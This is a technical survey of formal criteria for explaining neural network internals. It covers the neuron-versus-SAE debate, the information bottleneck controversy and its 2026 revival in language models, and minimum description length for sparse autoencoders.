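# Formal criteria from information theory, game theory and physics for explaining the internals of neural networks

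## The parts of a neural network and the job of a formal criterion

Mechanistic interpretability is the branch of machine-learning research that tries to explain how a neural network's internal numbers and operations produce its outputs. It is needed because a training procedure adjusts millions or billions of numbers in the network until it performs well on examples, which leaves engineers with a working system but no description of how it works. Researchers have found many partial descriptions but have no agreed test for telling good ones from bad. Several groups have therefore borrowed tests from other fields, such as information theory, game theory and statistical physics. In this report, a *formal criterion* is a mathematically defined quantity or condition that researchers use to choose, score or reject explanations of a network.

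### Networks and their components

In a feed-forward network, numbers pass through a series of layers in one direction. Each unit in a hidden layer, or *neuron*, multiplies its inputs by weights, adds a constant called a bias, and applies a simple nonlinear function to the sum, often one that replaces negative sums with zero. The weights and biases are the network's *parameters*, and they stay fixed once training ends. A neuron's output is its *activation*, which changes with the network's input.

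Two neurons are enough to compute whether exactly one of two switches is on. With x₁ and x₂ each equal to 0 or 1:

h₁ = max(0, x₁ + x₂)

h₂ = max(0, x₁ + x₂ − 1)

y = h₁ − 2h₂

If one switch is on, the activations are 1 and 0 and the output is 1. If both are on, the activations are 2 and 1 and the output is 0. This network has nine parameters: six weights and three biases. Two of the biases are zero.

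Most language models are *transformers*. A transformer splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and looks up a vector for each one (a list of numbers, several thousand long in a large model). That vector is the starting value of the *residual stream*, a running total for each token position. Every later component reads the current total and adds its own result. *Attention heads* carry information between positions. For each token, a head computes a weighted average of vectors derived from that token and the earlier ones, choosing the weights itself, and adds a transformed version of the average to the total. *MLP (multilayer perceptron) blocks* are feed-forward networks with one hidden layer that process each position separately. After the last layer, the model converts the total into a probability for every possible next token. The training loss is low when the model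 gives high probabilities to the tokens that actually came next.

In a transformer, a "neuron" is a hidden unit of an MLP block. It multiplies a fixed vector by its activation and adds the result to the residual stream (Shone and Dunlap, 2026, *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*). It therefore directly moves the stream along a single line, by an amount that depends on the input. In many current models, the activation is a product of two terms and can be strongly positive or strongly negative, so some researchers treat a neuron's two signs, or *poles*, as separate units.

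### Features, superposition and circuits

A *feature* is a property of the input that the network represents, often as a direction in activation space, which has one axis for each activation. If French text consistently shifts a layer's activations relative to English text, that shift is a candidate direction for the feature "French".

A network may represent more features than it has dimensions, which researchers call *superposition*. Astral Codex Ten's *God Help Us, Let's Try To Understand AI Monosemanticity* gives an example in which two neurons hold five concepts, each a different combination of the two activations. Suppose the five directions are evenly spaced around a circle, 72 degrees apart. When only one concept is active, measuring along a neighbouring direction still picks up about 31% of its strength (the cosine of 72 degrees). This error does little harm while one concept is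 active at a time, but two active at once can look like a third. Superposition therefore suits rare features. Anthropic's interpretability team trained a very small network that had to represent 400 features with 30 neurons.

A *sparse autoencoder* (SAE) is a tool for undoing superposition. It is a second, separately trained network that rewrites an activation vector x as

x ≈ b + f₁d₁ + f₂d₂ + … + fₙdₙ

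where b is a constant vector, the d's are a long list of learned directions, and training pushes nearly all of the f's to zero on any one input. An activation vector of 4,000 numbers might become a sum of 50 entries from a list of 100,000, one of which is active only on text about bridges.

A *circuit* is a set of components and connections that carry out an identified computation. In the induction circuit, for example, one attention head records at each position which token came before it. A later head uses these records to find the token that followed the current token last time, and raises the probability that it will come next.

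To check whether a component matters, researchers remove it and measure the change in output. They call this *ablation*, and the result depends on what they put in the component's place. In the two-switch network, setting h₂ to zero makes only one of the four answers wrong. The output becomes 2 when both switches are on. Setting h₂ to 0.25, its average over the four inputs, makes all four answers wrong.

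### Information in bits

Several of the borrowed criteria are defined using three quantities from information theory. The first is *entropy*, which measures uncertainty. The entropy of a variable X that takes the value x with probability p(x) is H(X) = −Σ p(x) log₂ p(x), in bits. A fair coin has an entropy of 1 bit, and a coin that always lands heads has 0.

*Mutual information* is the number of bits by which knowing one variable reduces uncertainty about another: I(X;Y) = H(X) − H(X|Y), where H(X) is the uncertainty about X and H(X|Y) is the average uncertainty that remains once Y is known. Let X be a fair coin, which has 1 bit of uncertainty, and let Y be a noisy copy that is wrong one time in ten. Seeing the copy reduces the uncertainty to −0.9 log₂ 0.9 − 0.1 log₂ 0.1, or about 0.47 bits, so the copy carries about 0.53 bits. If the copy were wrong half the time, it would carry no information.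 A copy that is always wrong carries the full bit, since anyone who knows this can reverse it. Mutual information measures how much information about X can in principle be recovered from Y, regardless of how Y encodes it.

The *Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence* compares two probability distributions: D(P‖Q) = Σ p(x) log₂ (p(x)/q(x)). It is the average number of extra bits needed to code data from P with a code designed for Q. Before seeing the copy, an observer gives heads and tails 0.5 each; after a copy that shows heads, 0.9 and 0.1. The divergence of the later distribution from the earlier one is 0.53 bits, the same as the mutual information, which is the average of this divergence over the copy's possible values. In the opposite order the divergence is 0.74 bits, so it is not a distance in the ordinary sense. In work on language models, P is often the model's distribution over next tokens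 and Q the distribution after an ablation, so a divergence of zero means that the ablation did not change the distribution.

### One set of activations, many ways to divide it

All of these measurements need variables, and a network does not come with a list of them. In the two-switch network, for example, an analyst can replace h₁ and h₂ with s = h₁ + h₂ and d = h₁ − h₂. Both pairs describe the same activations correctly, and the output, now written as 1.5d − 0.5s, is the same as before on every input. But setting h₂ to zero while keeping h₁ fixed changes the output for one of the four inputs, while setting s to zero and keeping d fixed changes it for three.

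One argument for preferring h₁ and h₂ is that the network applies its nonlinear function to each of them separately, and not to other combinations of them. The residual stream has no such privileged axes. Apart from details of normalization, an engineer could rotate the whole space and adjust the weights on either side without changing any output. SAEs leave further choices open, because lists of different lengths yield different directions and more than one list may reconstruct the activations well.

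Even the idea that a feature is a direction is open to challenge. Experimenters can change a model's behaviour by adding a steering vector to its activations. In *Do Not Rely on the Linear Representation Hypothesis*, Hewitt (2026) trained a single steering vector that steered a model towards four different tasks when added at four different strengths. Hewitt also found pairs of vectors that each steered for one task but steered for an unrelated task when added together. If a direction stood for one concept, adding more of it should strengthen that concept. Hewitt searched for vectors that behave this way, so the results show that a network can process a direction in a highly nonlinear way, but not how often it does so in ordinary use.

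An explanation also has to say which connections matter, so even a perfect list of features would not be enough. Turner, Wu and Batson (2026) point out in *Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model* that features outnumber the dimensions of the residual stream through which they interact. Two features that never occur together can therefore have a large weight between them that serves no useful function. Someone reading the weights would mistake it for part of the mechanism.

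### The dispute over neurons

In 2026 researchers argued publicly about whether to use the oldest candidate part, the single neuron. Most had given up on neurons because many are *polysemantic*, meaning they respond to seemingly unrelated inputs (Anthropic, 2023). For example, one neuron in the image model Inception v1 responds to both cat faces and the fronts of cars. Researchers had proposed superposition as an explanation and used SAEs to work around the problem.

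Nick Cammarata's *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* challenged the older view in October 2026. Cammarata, a researcher at the interpretability company Goodfire, had helped to establish that view. The essay, which Cammarata calls a working hypothesis, claims that the classic examples were misreadings. When Cammarata retrained Inception v1 with ordinary architectural improvements and the same size and training data, 99–100% of the neurons in its last layer became easy to interpret, where earlier work had found almost none. In preliminary audits of the language model Qwen3-32B, about 90% of neuron poles had one main job, another 7% had two related jobs, and 2–4% were not yet understood. On this account, much apparent polysemanticity grows from a single origin. For example, one neuron that detected "iy" came to detect "diy" and then "do it yourself".

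In January, Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) had already reported in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* that MLP neurons give as sparse a set of features as SAEs do, and had traced circuits on them. In November, Cammarata and four co-authors followed the essay with measurements. Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026), in *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, studied Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, a mixture-of-experts model, in which a router sends each token to a few of many small MLPs. Ablating the weakest 92.2% of the expert neurons' activations on each pass raised the loss by only 2.9%. Using short descriptions written by AI agents, a judge model distinguished passages on which a neuron fires from random text with 95% accuracy. This test is easy, because little random text will touch on the neuron's subject. In a harder test, activations simulated from a neuron's description alone undid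 73% of the recoverable damage from ablating that neuron. Tigges and colleagues accept that some neurons are genuinely polysemantic.

In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, Shone and Dunlap (2026) studied what a neuron contributes to the output rather than what makes it fire. They found that a neuron contributes two unrelated concepts at once in about 1% or fewer of the cases they sampled. They also found that facts are spread over many neurons, but that these neurons generally represent concepts related to the fact. One neuron in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct raises the probability of the token "John" both for a prompt about the password-cracking tool John the Ripper and for one about the author of the fourth Gospel. An analyst would count this as two unrelated jobs when sorting by inputs, but as one when sorting by outputs.

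According to a summary of MIT Technology Review's reporting in *Media Monitor* (2026), Chris Potts of Stanford University called the essay little more than a hunch, and Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind found the work interesting but not a significant update to the larger picture. Jacob Hilton of the Alignment Research Center estimated that less than 0.01% of a leading model's internals is understood, and thought the essay would give the public unrealistic ideas about the field. The forum post *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026) responds with measurements, extending the sparsity test to 23 open models while holding the rise in loss at 2.9%. From the smallest Gemma 3 model to the largest, the share of neurons that must stay active on each token falls from 37.9% to 21.5%, so the larger model is cleaner by that measure, but the number of those neurons rises from about 14,000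 to about 286,000, which makes it harder to read.

There is now fairly strong evidence that many neurons have a describable role, but this doesn't establish that neurons are the right parts. Researchers who disagree on that question are partly measuring different things. Cammarata counts poles with one main job, and notes that the percentage depends on the threshold for weak activations and on what one views as "one thing". Shone and Dunlap count how often two concepts reach the output together. Neither figure shows how to combine hundreds of thousands of active neurons into an explanation of one prediction. Some researchers have stepped back from that goal. Lindsey (2026), in *Interpretability team priorities update*, reports that Anthropic's team has shifted substantially from fully decomposing models towards work that could help safety within about 18 months.

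### Three jobs for a criterion

Researchers cannot settle the dispute over neurons without defining "one job", and a formal criterion would help most with choosing the parts. Researchers also want to score how much each chosen part matters and to detect when structure forms during training. Success at one of these tasks does not carry over to the others. For example, a method can divide credit fairly among parts that were badly chosen.

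Four of the borrowed criteria are meant mainly for choosing parts. Under minimum description length, the best explanation is the one that takes the fewest bits to state together with its errors. Researchers use the theory of belief states to derive from the data what a good predictor must track, which is its probabilities over the hidden states of the process that generates the data. They then know what to look for in the activations. Natural latents are summary variables that account for what several observations have in common and that an observer could recover from only some of those observations. They are therefore candidates for concepts that different networks would share. Renormalization, a procedure from physics, removes fine detail step by step and keeps the quantities that still matter.

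The Shapley value scores each component by its average marginal contribution over all the orders in which the components could be added to the network. For groups of components, synergy measures the information available only from several components together, and redundancy measures the information that each component carries by itself.

Two criteria apply most directly to training. The information bottleneck is the principle that a good representation keeps what predicts the target and discards the rest of the input. Researchers have used it to track what each layer retains during training. The local learning coefficient, from singular learning theory, measures how fast the volume of nearly equally good parameter settings shrinks as the allowed increase in loss goes to zero. Researchers look for changes in it as signs that new structure has formed. For any explanation based on these criteria,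 advocates of causal abstraction would also require that interventions on the proposed algorithm have effects that match those of corresponding interventions on the network.

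## Mutual information between layers: the information bottleneck

Naftali Tishby, Fernando Pereira and William Bialek introduced the information bottleneck in 1999 as a general principle for summarizing data. In 2015 Tishby and Noga Zaslavsky proposed it as an account of how neural networks learn, treating every layer as a summary of the input. Researchers then argued for years about whether anyone can measure the quantities it depends on. In 2026 researchers revived the principle for large language models.

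### Each layer as a summary

Let X be the input, Y the target and Z all of a layer's activations, taken together as one variable. Then I(X;Z) measures how much the layer retains about the input, and I(Y;Z) how much it retains about the target. The best summary is the one that minimizes

I(X;Z) − βI(Y;Z)

where β is the number of bits of input information that one bit about the target is worth. When β is close to zero, the best summary is a constant, which retains nothing. As β grows, the best summary retains more, until it holds everything in the input that bears on the target.

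The two-switch network from the previous section is a small example. Its four inputs, if equally likely, carry 2 bits, and the target (whether exactly one switch is on) carries 1. The hidden activations are the same whichever single switch is on, so they retain only 1.5 bits about the input, though they retain the full bit about the target. The output retains 1 bit about the target and 1 bit about the input, the minimum needed to predict the target perfectly. The hidden layer's extra half bit records whether matching switches are on or off, which doesn't affect the target.

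Researchers plot the two quantities against each other in the *information plane*. Solving the minimization for every β gives a curve that shows the most information about the target that any summary can hold for a given amount of information about the input. The curve depends only on the joint distribution of X and Y, so it sets the same limit for every architecture. Someone who knew that distribution could calculate how far any layer of any network falls below the curve.

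By the data processing inequality, a layer cannot hold more information about the input than the layer that feeds it. Any reversible recoding of a layer leaves both of its mutual information values unchanged. For example, replacing h₁ and h₂ with their sum and difference does not move the hidden layer in the information plane. An analyst can therefore compare networks without first deciding whether neurons, SAE directions or something else are the right parts. For the same reason, the information bottleneck cannot identify the right parts or show whether single neurons hold the information or only several of them together.

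### Fitting and compression

Shwartz-Ziv and Tishby (2017), in *Opening the black box of Deep Neural Networks via Information*, tested the theory on a task with few enough inputs to list them all. Each input was one of 4,096 equally likely patterns of 12 binary digits, and a rule sorted the patterns into two classes of about equal size. The networks had up to seven hidden layers, narrowing from 12 neurons to 2. Their activation function was tanh, an S-shaped curve that levels off at −1 and 1. Training used stochastic gradient descent, which adjusts the weights repeatedly, each time using a small random batch of examples.

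To measure information, Schwartz-Ziv and Tishby divided the range from −1 to 1 into 30 equal bins and recorded only which bin each activation fell into. They counted how often each combination of bins occurred across all 4,096 patterns. They repeated the procedure with 50 random initializations, training each network on its own random sample of the patterns, usually 85% of them.

The layers moved through the information plane in two phases. In what Shwartz-Ziv and Tishby call the fitting phase, the first few hundred epochs (passes through the training data), the layers' information about the target rose. In the compression phase, which took up most of the 10,000 or so epochs, their information about the input fell. Different initializations followed similar paths. By the end of training, the layers lay on or very close to the theoretical bound.

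The turn came at about epoch 350, when the average push that the examples give to the weights became smaller than its random variation from batch to batch. Schwartz-Ziv and Tishby argue that the weights then wander at random among settings with low error, which erases details of the input that the target does not depend on. They believe this compression is largely why deep networks generalize to examples outside the training data. They also conclude that interpreting single neurons can be meaningless, because a huge number of different networks perform almost equally well.

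Some of their results complicate this account. When they trained on only 5% of the patterns, the compression phase also destroyed information about the target. They could not estimate the information plane for large networks. On MNIST, a standard set of handwritten digits, they checked only that the weight updates showed the same change from steady to random.

### Three neurons and a choice of bins

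A general theory of deep learning should hold for other activation functions. In *On the information bottleneck theory of deep learning*, Saxe, Bansal and colleagues (2019) reran the experiment with tanh and reproduced both phases. When they replaced tanh with the more widely used ReLU, the function max(0, x) from the two-switch network, information about the input rose throughout training in every ReLU layer, so there was no compression phase.

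They explain the difference with a model that has one input neuron, one hidden neuron and one output neuron. The input X follows a standard normal distribution, and the hidden activation is f(wX), where w is a weight and f is the activation function. An observer sees only which bin the activation falls into. Since the input fully determines the bin, the mutual information between the input and the bin equals the entropy of the bin.

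With tanh and a very small weight, the activations cluster near zero and occupy few bins. At a weight of 1, they spread almost evenly over all 30 bins and carry about 4.9 bits, close to the maximum of log₂ 30. At a weight of 10, most inputs land on one of the flat ends of the curve, and the information falls to about 2.0 bits. At a weight of 100, it is about 1.15 bits. As the weight grows further, the information approaches 1 bit, because the bins distinguish only positive inputs from negative ones.

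ReLU has no upper limit. Half of the inputs still give zero, but as the weight grows, the outputs for the other half spread over more and more bins of fixed width. Once the weight is large, each doubling of the weight adds about half a bit of mutual information.

Weights usually grow during training. A tanh network with small weights is almost linear, so it can compute anything more complicated only after its weights have grown. It will then show a compression phase when measured with evenly spaced bins, regardless of what it has learned to ignore.

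Moreover, the network itself computes with unbinned activations. Because tanh is invertible, the input can be recovered exactly from the exact hidden activation, so the true mutual information is infinite for a continuous input. In the 4,096-pattern task, it is 12 bits as long as every pattern gives a different set of activations. Neither value can decline gradually over thousands of epochs, so the decline in the published plots must come from the bins.

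Saxe and colleagues confirmed this by changing the bins. When they spaced the bins evenly in the neuron's input instead of its output, compression disappeared from most layers of the same tanh network. When they used the computer's full numerical precision, the measured information stayed at 12 bits in most layers.

Adding noise to the activations when measuring them also gives a finite answer but has a similar drawback. A linear network that multiplies its input by 3 and then by 1 computes the same function as one that multiplies by 1 and then by 3. With a standard Gaussian input and noise of variance 1 added to the hidden activation, the first carries ½ log₂(1 + 9), or about 1.66 bits, and the second ½ log₂(1 + 1), or 0.5 bits. Once an analyst adds noise or bins, the measured values are no longer guaranteed to have the two properties that made mutual information attractive, which are invariance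 under reversible recoding and the data processing inequality.

Saxe and colleagues tested the rest of the theory too:

- **Larger networks.** On MNIST, they estimated information by a different method, which assumes a small amount of Gaussian noise. The tanh network compressed. The ReLU network did so only in its final layer, which used an S-shaped function.
- **Randomness.** They trained networks on the full dataset at every step, which removes the random variation between batches. The tanh networks compressed just as much. The change from steady to noisy updates also occurred in networks that never compressed.
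- **Generalization.** Some linear networks generalized well without compressing. Some tanh networks, trained on 30% of the data, compressed and still overfitted.

A linear network trained on 100 inputs, of which 30 affected the target and 70 were pure noise, behaved in one respect as Tishby's theory would suggest. Total information about the input did not fall, but information about the 70 irrelevant inputs rose and then fell while information about the relevant ones was still growing. Networks can therefore learn to discard information that a task does not need, but they do so while fitting, and a measure of total input information can miss it.

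### Noise, adaptive bins and exact calculation

The argument soon became heated. Schwartz-Ziv and Tishby responded on the public review forum OpenReview that their critics did not know how to estimate mutual information correctly, and presented a ReLU network that did compress (Lorenzen, Igel and Nielsen, 2021, *Information Bottleneck*). Saxe and colleagues tried two more estimators and still found no compression with ReLU.

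Goldfeld, van den Berg and colleagues (2019), in *Estimating Information Flow in Deep Neural Networks*, made mutual information meaningful by adding Gaussian noise to the output of every hidden neuron, during both training and measurement, so that information is lost between layers. Moderate noise had little effect on accuracy. An MNIST classifier made about 50 errors without noise and 51 with noise of standard deviation 0.1, but about 2,200 with noise of standard deviation 0.5.

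In these noisy networks compression can be real, and Goldfeld and colleagues attribute it to clustering. During training, the activations for inputs of the same class move closer together, until the noise makes them hard to tell apart. Binned estimates of mutual information in an ordinary network track the same process, because clustered activations occupy fewer bins. On this reading, the 2017 plots showed a real change in the geometry of the activations that was mislabeled as compression.

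Clustering can occur without an activation function that has two flat ends. Goldfeld and colleagues found compression in a small example with leaky ReLU, which has no flat ends. This contradicts the more general form of Saxe and colleagues' claim about activation functions, but the two groups agree on generalization. When Goldfeld and colleagues added a penalty that kept the tanh neurons away from their flat ends, compression almost vanished and test accuracy rose from 97% to 98%.

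Chelombiev, Houghton and O'Donnell (2019), in *Adaptive Estimators Show Information Compression in Deep Neural Networks*, objected to how Saxe and colleagues had binned activations in ReLU networks. A single set of bins extended to the largest activation in any layer at any point in training, so at some epochs nearly all of a layer's activity could fall into the lowest bin. Chelombiev and colleagues instead chose new bins for each layer and epoch, with equal numbers of distinct activation values in each bin. Depending on the initialization, ReLU networks then compressed, only fitted, or did neither, and these effects mostly cancelled out when averaged over 50 initializations. A standard penalty on large weights made ReLU networks compress. Compression correlated with generalization only in the last layer.

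Lorenzen and colleagues avoided estimating mutual information by training networks in which each activation can take at most 256 values. The bins are then part of the network's computation, so the mutual information is finite and can be computed exactly. On the original task, the output layer compressed in both tanh and ReLU networks. The last hidden layer also compressed with tanh, but no hidden layer did with ReLU. A digit classifier with a hidden layer of only two neurons showed some compression and reached about 90% accuracy. Wider networks reached over 95%, but the mutual information in almost every layer stayed at its maximum throughout training. Lorenzen and colleagues call the exact information bottleneck "a limited tool for analysing deep learning".

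*On Information Plane Analyses of Neural Network Classifiers* (Geiger, 2020) tabulates 20 studies, of which six found compression, five did not and nine had mixed results. Geiger warns that results from different estimators cannot be compared directly, and judges the evidence against a causal link between compression and generalization more convincing than the evidence for one. Geiger still considers the information plane useful for picturing geometric change, provided that readers know how it was made.

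### The revival in language models

Conklin, Hosking and colleagues (2026) argued in *Learning is Forgetting* that training a language model is a form of lossy compression, like the MP3 format, which saves space by discarding sounds that people cannot hear. Earlier estimators of mutual information needed too much memory or computation for such models. Conklin and colleagues used an estimator called soft entropy, which needs only a single pass of the text through the model.

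The estimator first scales each activation vector to length 1, so that only its direction counts. It then compares the vector with 100 directions chosen at random and divides a total weight of 1 among them, giving more to those that are closer. A setting called the temperature determines how sharply the weight concentrates on the closest ones. Averaging these weights over all the text gives a distribution over the 100 directions, whose entropy is H(Z). Repeating the average for only those positions with a given label x gives H(Z|x), and

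I(X;Z) = H(Z) − Σ P(x) H(Z|x)

Conklin and colleagues divide each entropy by its maximum, log 100, and average over the layers.

Ideally, the input label X would be all the text before a given position, but almost every long context occurs only once. The paper therefore uses the current token alone, or the last two, three or four tokens. The target Y is the same number of tokens after that position. The paper measures how close a model is to the bound with the ratio I(Y;Z)/I(X;Z), called optimality.

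OLMo2 7B is an open model with 7 billion parameters, whose developers published copies saved during training. On 10,000 samples of web text, its training showed two phases. In the first, information about both the input and the target grew. In the second, as the loss began to level off, information about the input fell and the ratio rose. With single-token labels, target information held steady in the second phase, as in the 2017 experiment. With labels of three or four tokens, target information also fell. Conklin and colleagues suggest this is because the text before and after a given point is so similar in kind that a model can hardly compress one without the other.

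The 32-billion-parameter version behaved like the 7B. The 1-billion-parameter version completed the first phase, but then oscillated and drifted slowly away from the bound. SmolLM2 1.7B, from another family, also failed to approach the bound. Size alone does not explain the difference, because in the Pythia family the 1.4B model compressed while the 6.9B model was still expanding late in training. Both Pythia models were trained on about 300 billion tokens, compared with 4 trillion for OLMo2 1B. Conklin and colleagues suggest that compression depends on a model's size relative to the data it has to compress.

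They also compared 47 open models from six families on six benchmarks of knowledge, reasoning and instruction-following:

| Measure of the model's activations | Correlation with average benchmark score |
|---|---|
| Information about the input token | −0.38 |
| Information about the target token | 0.08 (not significant) |
| Ratio of target to input information | 0.52 |
| Information about human preference | 0.76 |

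The measure in the last row is how much information the activations carry about which of two answers to the same prompt human raters preferred. On the instruction-following benchmark alone, this preference information had some predictive value (0.39), while the ratio had none (0.07).

### The old objection and the new estimator

Scaling every vector to length 1 removes the effect that Saxe and colleagues found in tanh networks, because growing weights can no longer push activations into the outermost bins. Multiplying a whole layer by a constant also leaves the estimate unchanged, but stretching the layer unevenly can still change it. For example, the vectors (1, 1) and (1, −1) are at right angles. If the first axis is made ten times longer, they become (10, 1) and (10, −1), which are only 11 degrees apart, and the estimator will treat them as nearly the same. In a simple feed-forward network,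 the next layer's weights could undo the stretch exactly, so the estimate can change even when the network's output does not.

The short labels rule out an infinite value, because a layer cannot hold more information about a token than the token's entropy. But the true value is probably constant. Geiger points out that most networks give each example in a dataset its own activation vector. If that is so here, the exact vector always identifies the current token, and the true I(X;Z) equals the entropy of the tokens throughout training. Any fall in the estimate would then come from the blurring, as it did in 2017.

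The size of the estimates supports this reading. With 100 reference directions, the maximum possible estimate is log₂ 100, or about 6.6 bits. The highest single-token value among the finished models is 0.15 of that maximum, or about 1 bit. Identifying one token in a vocabulary of tens of thousands takes several times as much information.

The temperature controls the amount of blurring. Conklin and colleagues set it to approximately 1/√(2d log m), where d is the number of dimensions and m is the number of reference directions, which makes models of different widths comparable. For OLMo2 32B, it is about 0.005. The temperature does not correspond to any noise in the model or to the smallest difference that later layers can use, so Saxe and colleagues' question about why this particular blur should matter remains unanswered. The results are still more robust than the tanh result, because the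 two phases remained when Conklin and colleagues used 50 reference directions instead of 100, and when they used two other datasets.

Their claim that models approach *optimal* compression is weaker, because the bound they use is the straight line I(Y;Z) = I(X;Z). They acknowledge that this is generally looser than the true bound, which they could not compute for the largest vocabularies. In the noisy coin example from the previous section, a summary that keeps the original coin exactly holds 1 bit about the input and 0.53 bits about the noisy copy. No summary could hold more about the copy, but the ratio of I(Y;Z) to I(X;Z) is still only 0.53, compared with 1 on the straight line.

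The line is not strictly a bound when labels are short. At the word "of" in "United States of America", the activations can hold information about "America" that comes from "United States". A single-token label leaves those two words out, so target information could in principle exceed input information. Some of the four-token estimates do cross the line, which Conklin and colleagues attribute to sparse data and to the models being close to the line.

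The correlations with benchmark scores do not depend on any of this. A statistic that takes little compute to calculate from a model's activations on ordinary web text moderately predicts the model's benchmark scores before it is tested. This result calls for caution because the 47 models come from six families, so they are not independent cases, and different families divide text into different tokens. The strongest correlation also has little to do with the bottleneck. Conklin and colleagues note that their preference data often favour the more relevant or correct answer. A model whose activations separate good answers from bad ones can be expected to score well, whether or not it has compressed anything.

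### What late layers and logits retain

If training discards details that a task does not need, those details should be hard to find in the last layers. In *What do your logits know?*, Fedzechkina, Gualdoni and colleagues (2026) looked for them in three models that take images and text. They showed each model a picture of simple objects and asked for a one-word answer to a question such as whether the picture contained a blue sphere. They then trained simple classifiers, called probes, to read other facts about the picture from the model's internals.

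The residual stream retained almost everything they looked for, including details that the question did not mention, such as the object's material and the number of objects in the background. Even the logits, the scores that a model converts into probabilities for the next token, retained a good deal. For the colour of the object in Qwen3-VL-8B, where guessing gives 12% accuracy, probes reached the following:

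| What the probe could read | Accuracy on colour |
|---|---|
| Best layer of the residual stream | 85% |
| Top logits, two for each layer of the model | 85% |
| Only the top 20 logits for each answer | up to 48% |
| The top two logits ("Yes" and "No") | 14% |

Only the narrowest output came close to discarding the colour. Probes recovered attributes from the logits more accurately when the question had mentioned them, so the logits retained more of what the task required. However, a probe shows that information is present, not that the model uses it.

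These results are compatible with those of Conklin and colleagues. Activation vectors can become more similar in overall direction while small differences between them still encode a sphere's colour, and a probe can find those differences even when the soft-entropy estimate blurs them away. But in that case, "forgetting" is a misleading word for a fall in the estimate. Fedzechkina and colleagues also point out that each component of a transformer adds to the residual stream, so earlier information tends to survive, which works against compression.

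A more basic difficulty is that the information bottleneck defines a good summary relative to a fixed target, and a general-purpose model does not have one. A user's second question about a picture may concern exactly the detail that the first made irrelevant. An analyst can still pick a target, as Saxe and colleagues did when they separated relevant from irrelevant inputs, and ask how much a layer retains about it. The answer then depends on that choice, and a layer that looks wasteful for one question may be close to ideal for the range of questions users ask.

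## The shortest description as the best explanation

The information bottleneck cannot choose between two sets of variables that an analyst can convert into each other, but one set may take fewer bits to write down. *Minimum description length* (MDL) is a principle that statisticians use to choose between models of data. The best model is the one with the smallest total

L(model) + L(data | model)

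where L(model) is the number of bits it takes to state the model, and L(data | model) is the number it takes to state the data to someone who already has the model. Writing out 1,000 coin tosses takes 1,000 bits. If 900 are heads, a sender can spend about 10 bits on stating that number and then about 469 on the tosses, because predictable tosses take fewer bits. A "model" that listed every toss would leave nothing to correct but would itself take 1,000 bits.

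In interpretability, the explanation serves as the model, and the data are whatever it has to account for, such as a network's activations or outputs. Adding detail makes the explanation longer but reduces the corrections it needs, so an explanation can be too detailed as well as too crude.

### The cost of a sparse code

Suppose that a sender and a receiver have the same SAE, and the sender wants to transmit a layer's activations for one token. Only the active entries matter. Picking one entry out of a dictionary of D takes log₂ D bits, and stating its value takes b bits. With k active entries, the cost is

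k(log₂ D + b)

Ayonrinde, Pearce and Sharkey (2024), in *Interpretability as Compression*, used this formula as an upper bound on the length of an SAE's explanation. Researchers often prefer the SAE with the fewest active entries among those with similar errors, and the formula shows how that can mislead:

| Active entries (k) | Dictionary entries (D) | Bits per active entry | Bits per token |
|---|---|---|---|
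| 40 | 16,384 | 14 + 8 | 880 |
| 35 | 1,048,576 | 20 + 8 | 980 |

The larger dictionary gives a sparser but longer code. With 35 active entries, its code would be shorter only if the dictionary had fewer than about 145,000 entries. The order of the active entries doesn't matter, so leaving it out could shorten both codes, to about 721 bits for the smaller dictionary and 847 for the larger, but the ranking would stay the same.

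The sender also has to transmit the dictionary once. If each direction consists of 768 numbers of 8 bits, the two dictionaries take about 0.1 billion and 6.4 billion bits. This adds 0.1 and 6.4 bits per token when spread over a billion tokens, but 10 and 644 when spread over 10 million.

For GPT-2, an older language model, Ayonrinde and colleagues compared a published SAE with two extremes. At 7 bits per value, the SAE, with 65 of its 25,000 entries active, needs 1,405 bits per token. Sending the layer's 768 activations directly needs 5,376. The other extreme is a dictionary with one entry for every possible 128-token text, so only one entry is active at a time. They report 13,993 bits for this dictionary, but they seem to have multiplied the two terms in the formula's brackets instead of adding them. Adding them gives about 2,006 bits.

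The SAE still has the shorter code, but it loses 7% of the variance in the activations. If encoding the missing part took more than about 0.8 bits for each of the 768 numbers, the SAE's code would no longer be shorter. A better argument against the giant dictionary is that it is too large to transmit.

### Features that make sense separately

A description can be short but unreadable, like a compressed computer file. Ayonrinde and colleagues therefore add a second requirement, *independent additivity*, under which the explanation of several features together should be approximately the sum of their separate explanations. Otherwise, someone studying a dictionary of 16,384 features might have to consider 134 million pairs. An ordinary sparse autoencoder (SAE) meets the requirement because it adds up fixed directions.

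The requirement also affects *feature splitting*, in which a larger dictionary replaces one feature with several narrower ones, such as dozens of features for the letter "P" in different contexts. In a small model of the problem, two properties, A and B, are each either present or absent. An SAE can represent them with two features, or with three that never occur together: "A only", "B only" and "both". Three features always give a sparser code. If A and B are each present on 10% of tokens, the formulas of Ayonrinde and colleagues give:

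| Tokens with both A and B | Number of features | Average number active | Bits per token |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% (chance level) | 2 | 0.20 | 0.94 |
| 1% (chance level) | 3 | 0.19 | 0.95 |
| 8% | 2 | 0.20 | 0.94 |
| 8% | 3 | 0.12 | 0.69 |

Splitting shortens the description only when the combination is common enough to justify its own entry. These totals assume that the sender codes each feature separately, as independent additivity requires. A sender who could code the features jointly would need the same number of bits for two features as for three, because either set determines the other. Without that requirement, description length, like mutual information, would not favor either set.

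Ayonrinde and colleagues tested their approach on MNIST's handwritten digits. They trained SAEs of different widths, kept those with the same reconstruction error, and rounded each active value to about 5 bits. Narrow SAEs with many active features learned small fragments of digits, while wide SAEs with few active features learned nearly whole digits that resembled training images. An SAE between these extremes gave the shortest description, and its features looked like pen strokes that several digits share.

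The result is encouraging, but Ayonrinde and colleagues judged the features by eye, on images whose parts people can already name. They also left out the bits needed to describe the dictionary. MNIST has only 60,000 training images, so at 8 bits per pixel, every 1,000 dictionary entries would add about 100 bits per image. Counting these bits would favour narrower dictionaries.

### Decomposing the weights

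An SAE describes the results of a network's computations but not the weights that produced them. In *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*, Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues (2026) instead look for short descriptions of the weights, using a method they call adversarial parameter decomposition (VPD).

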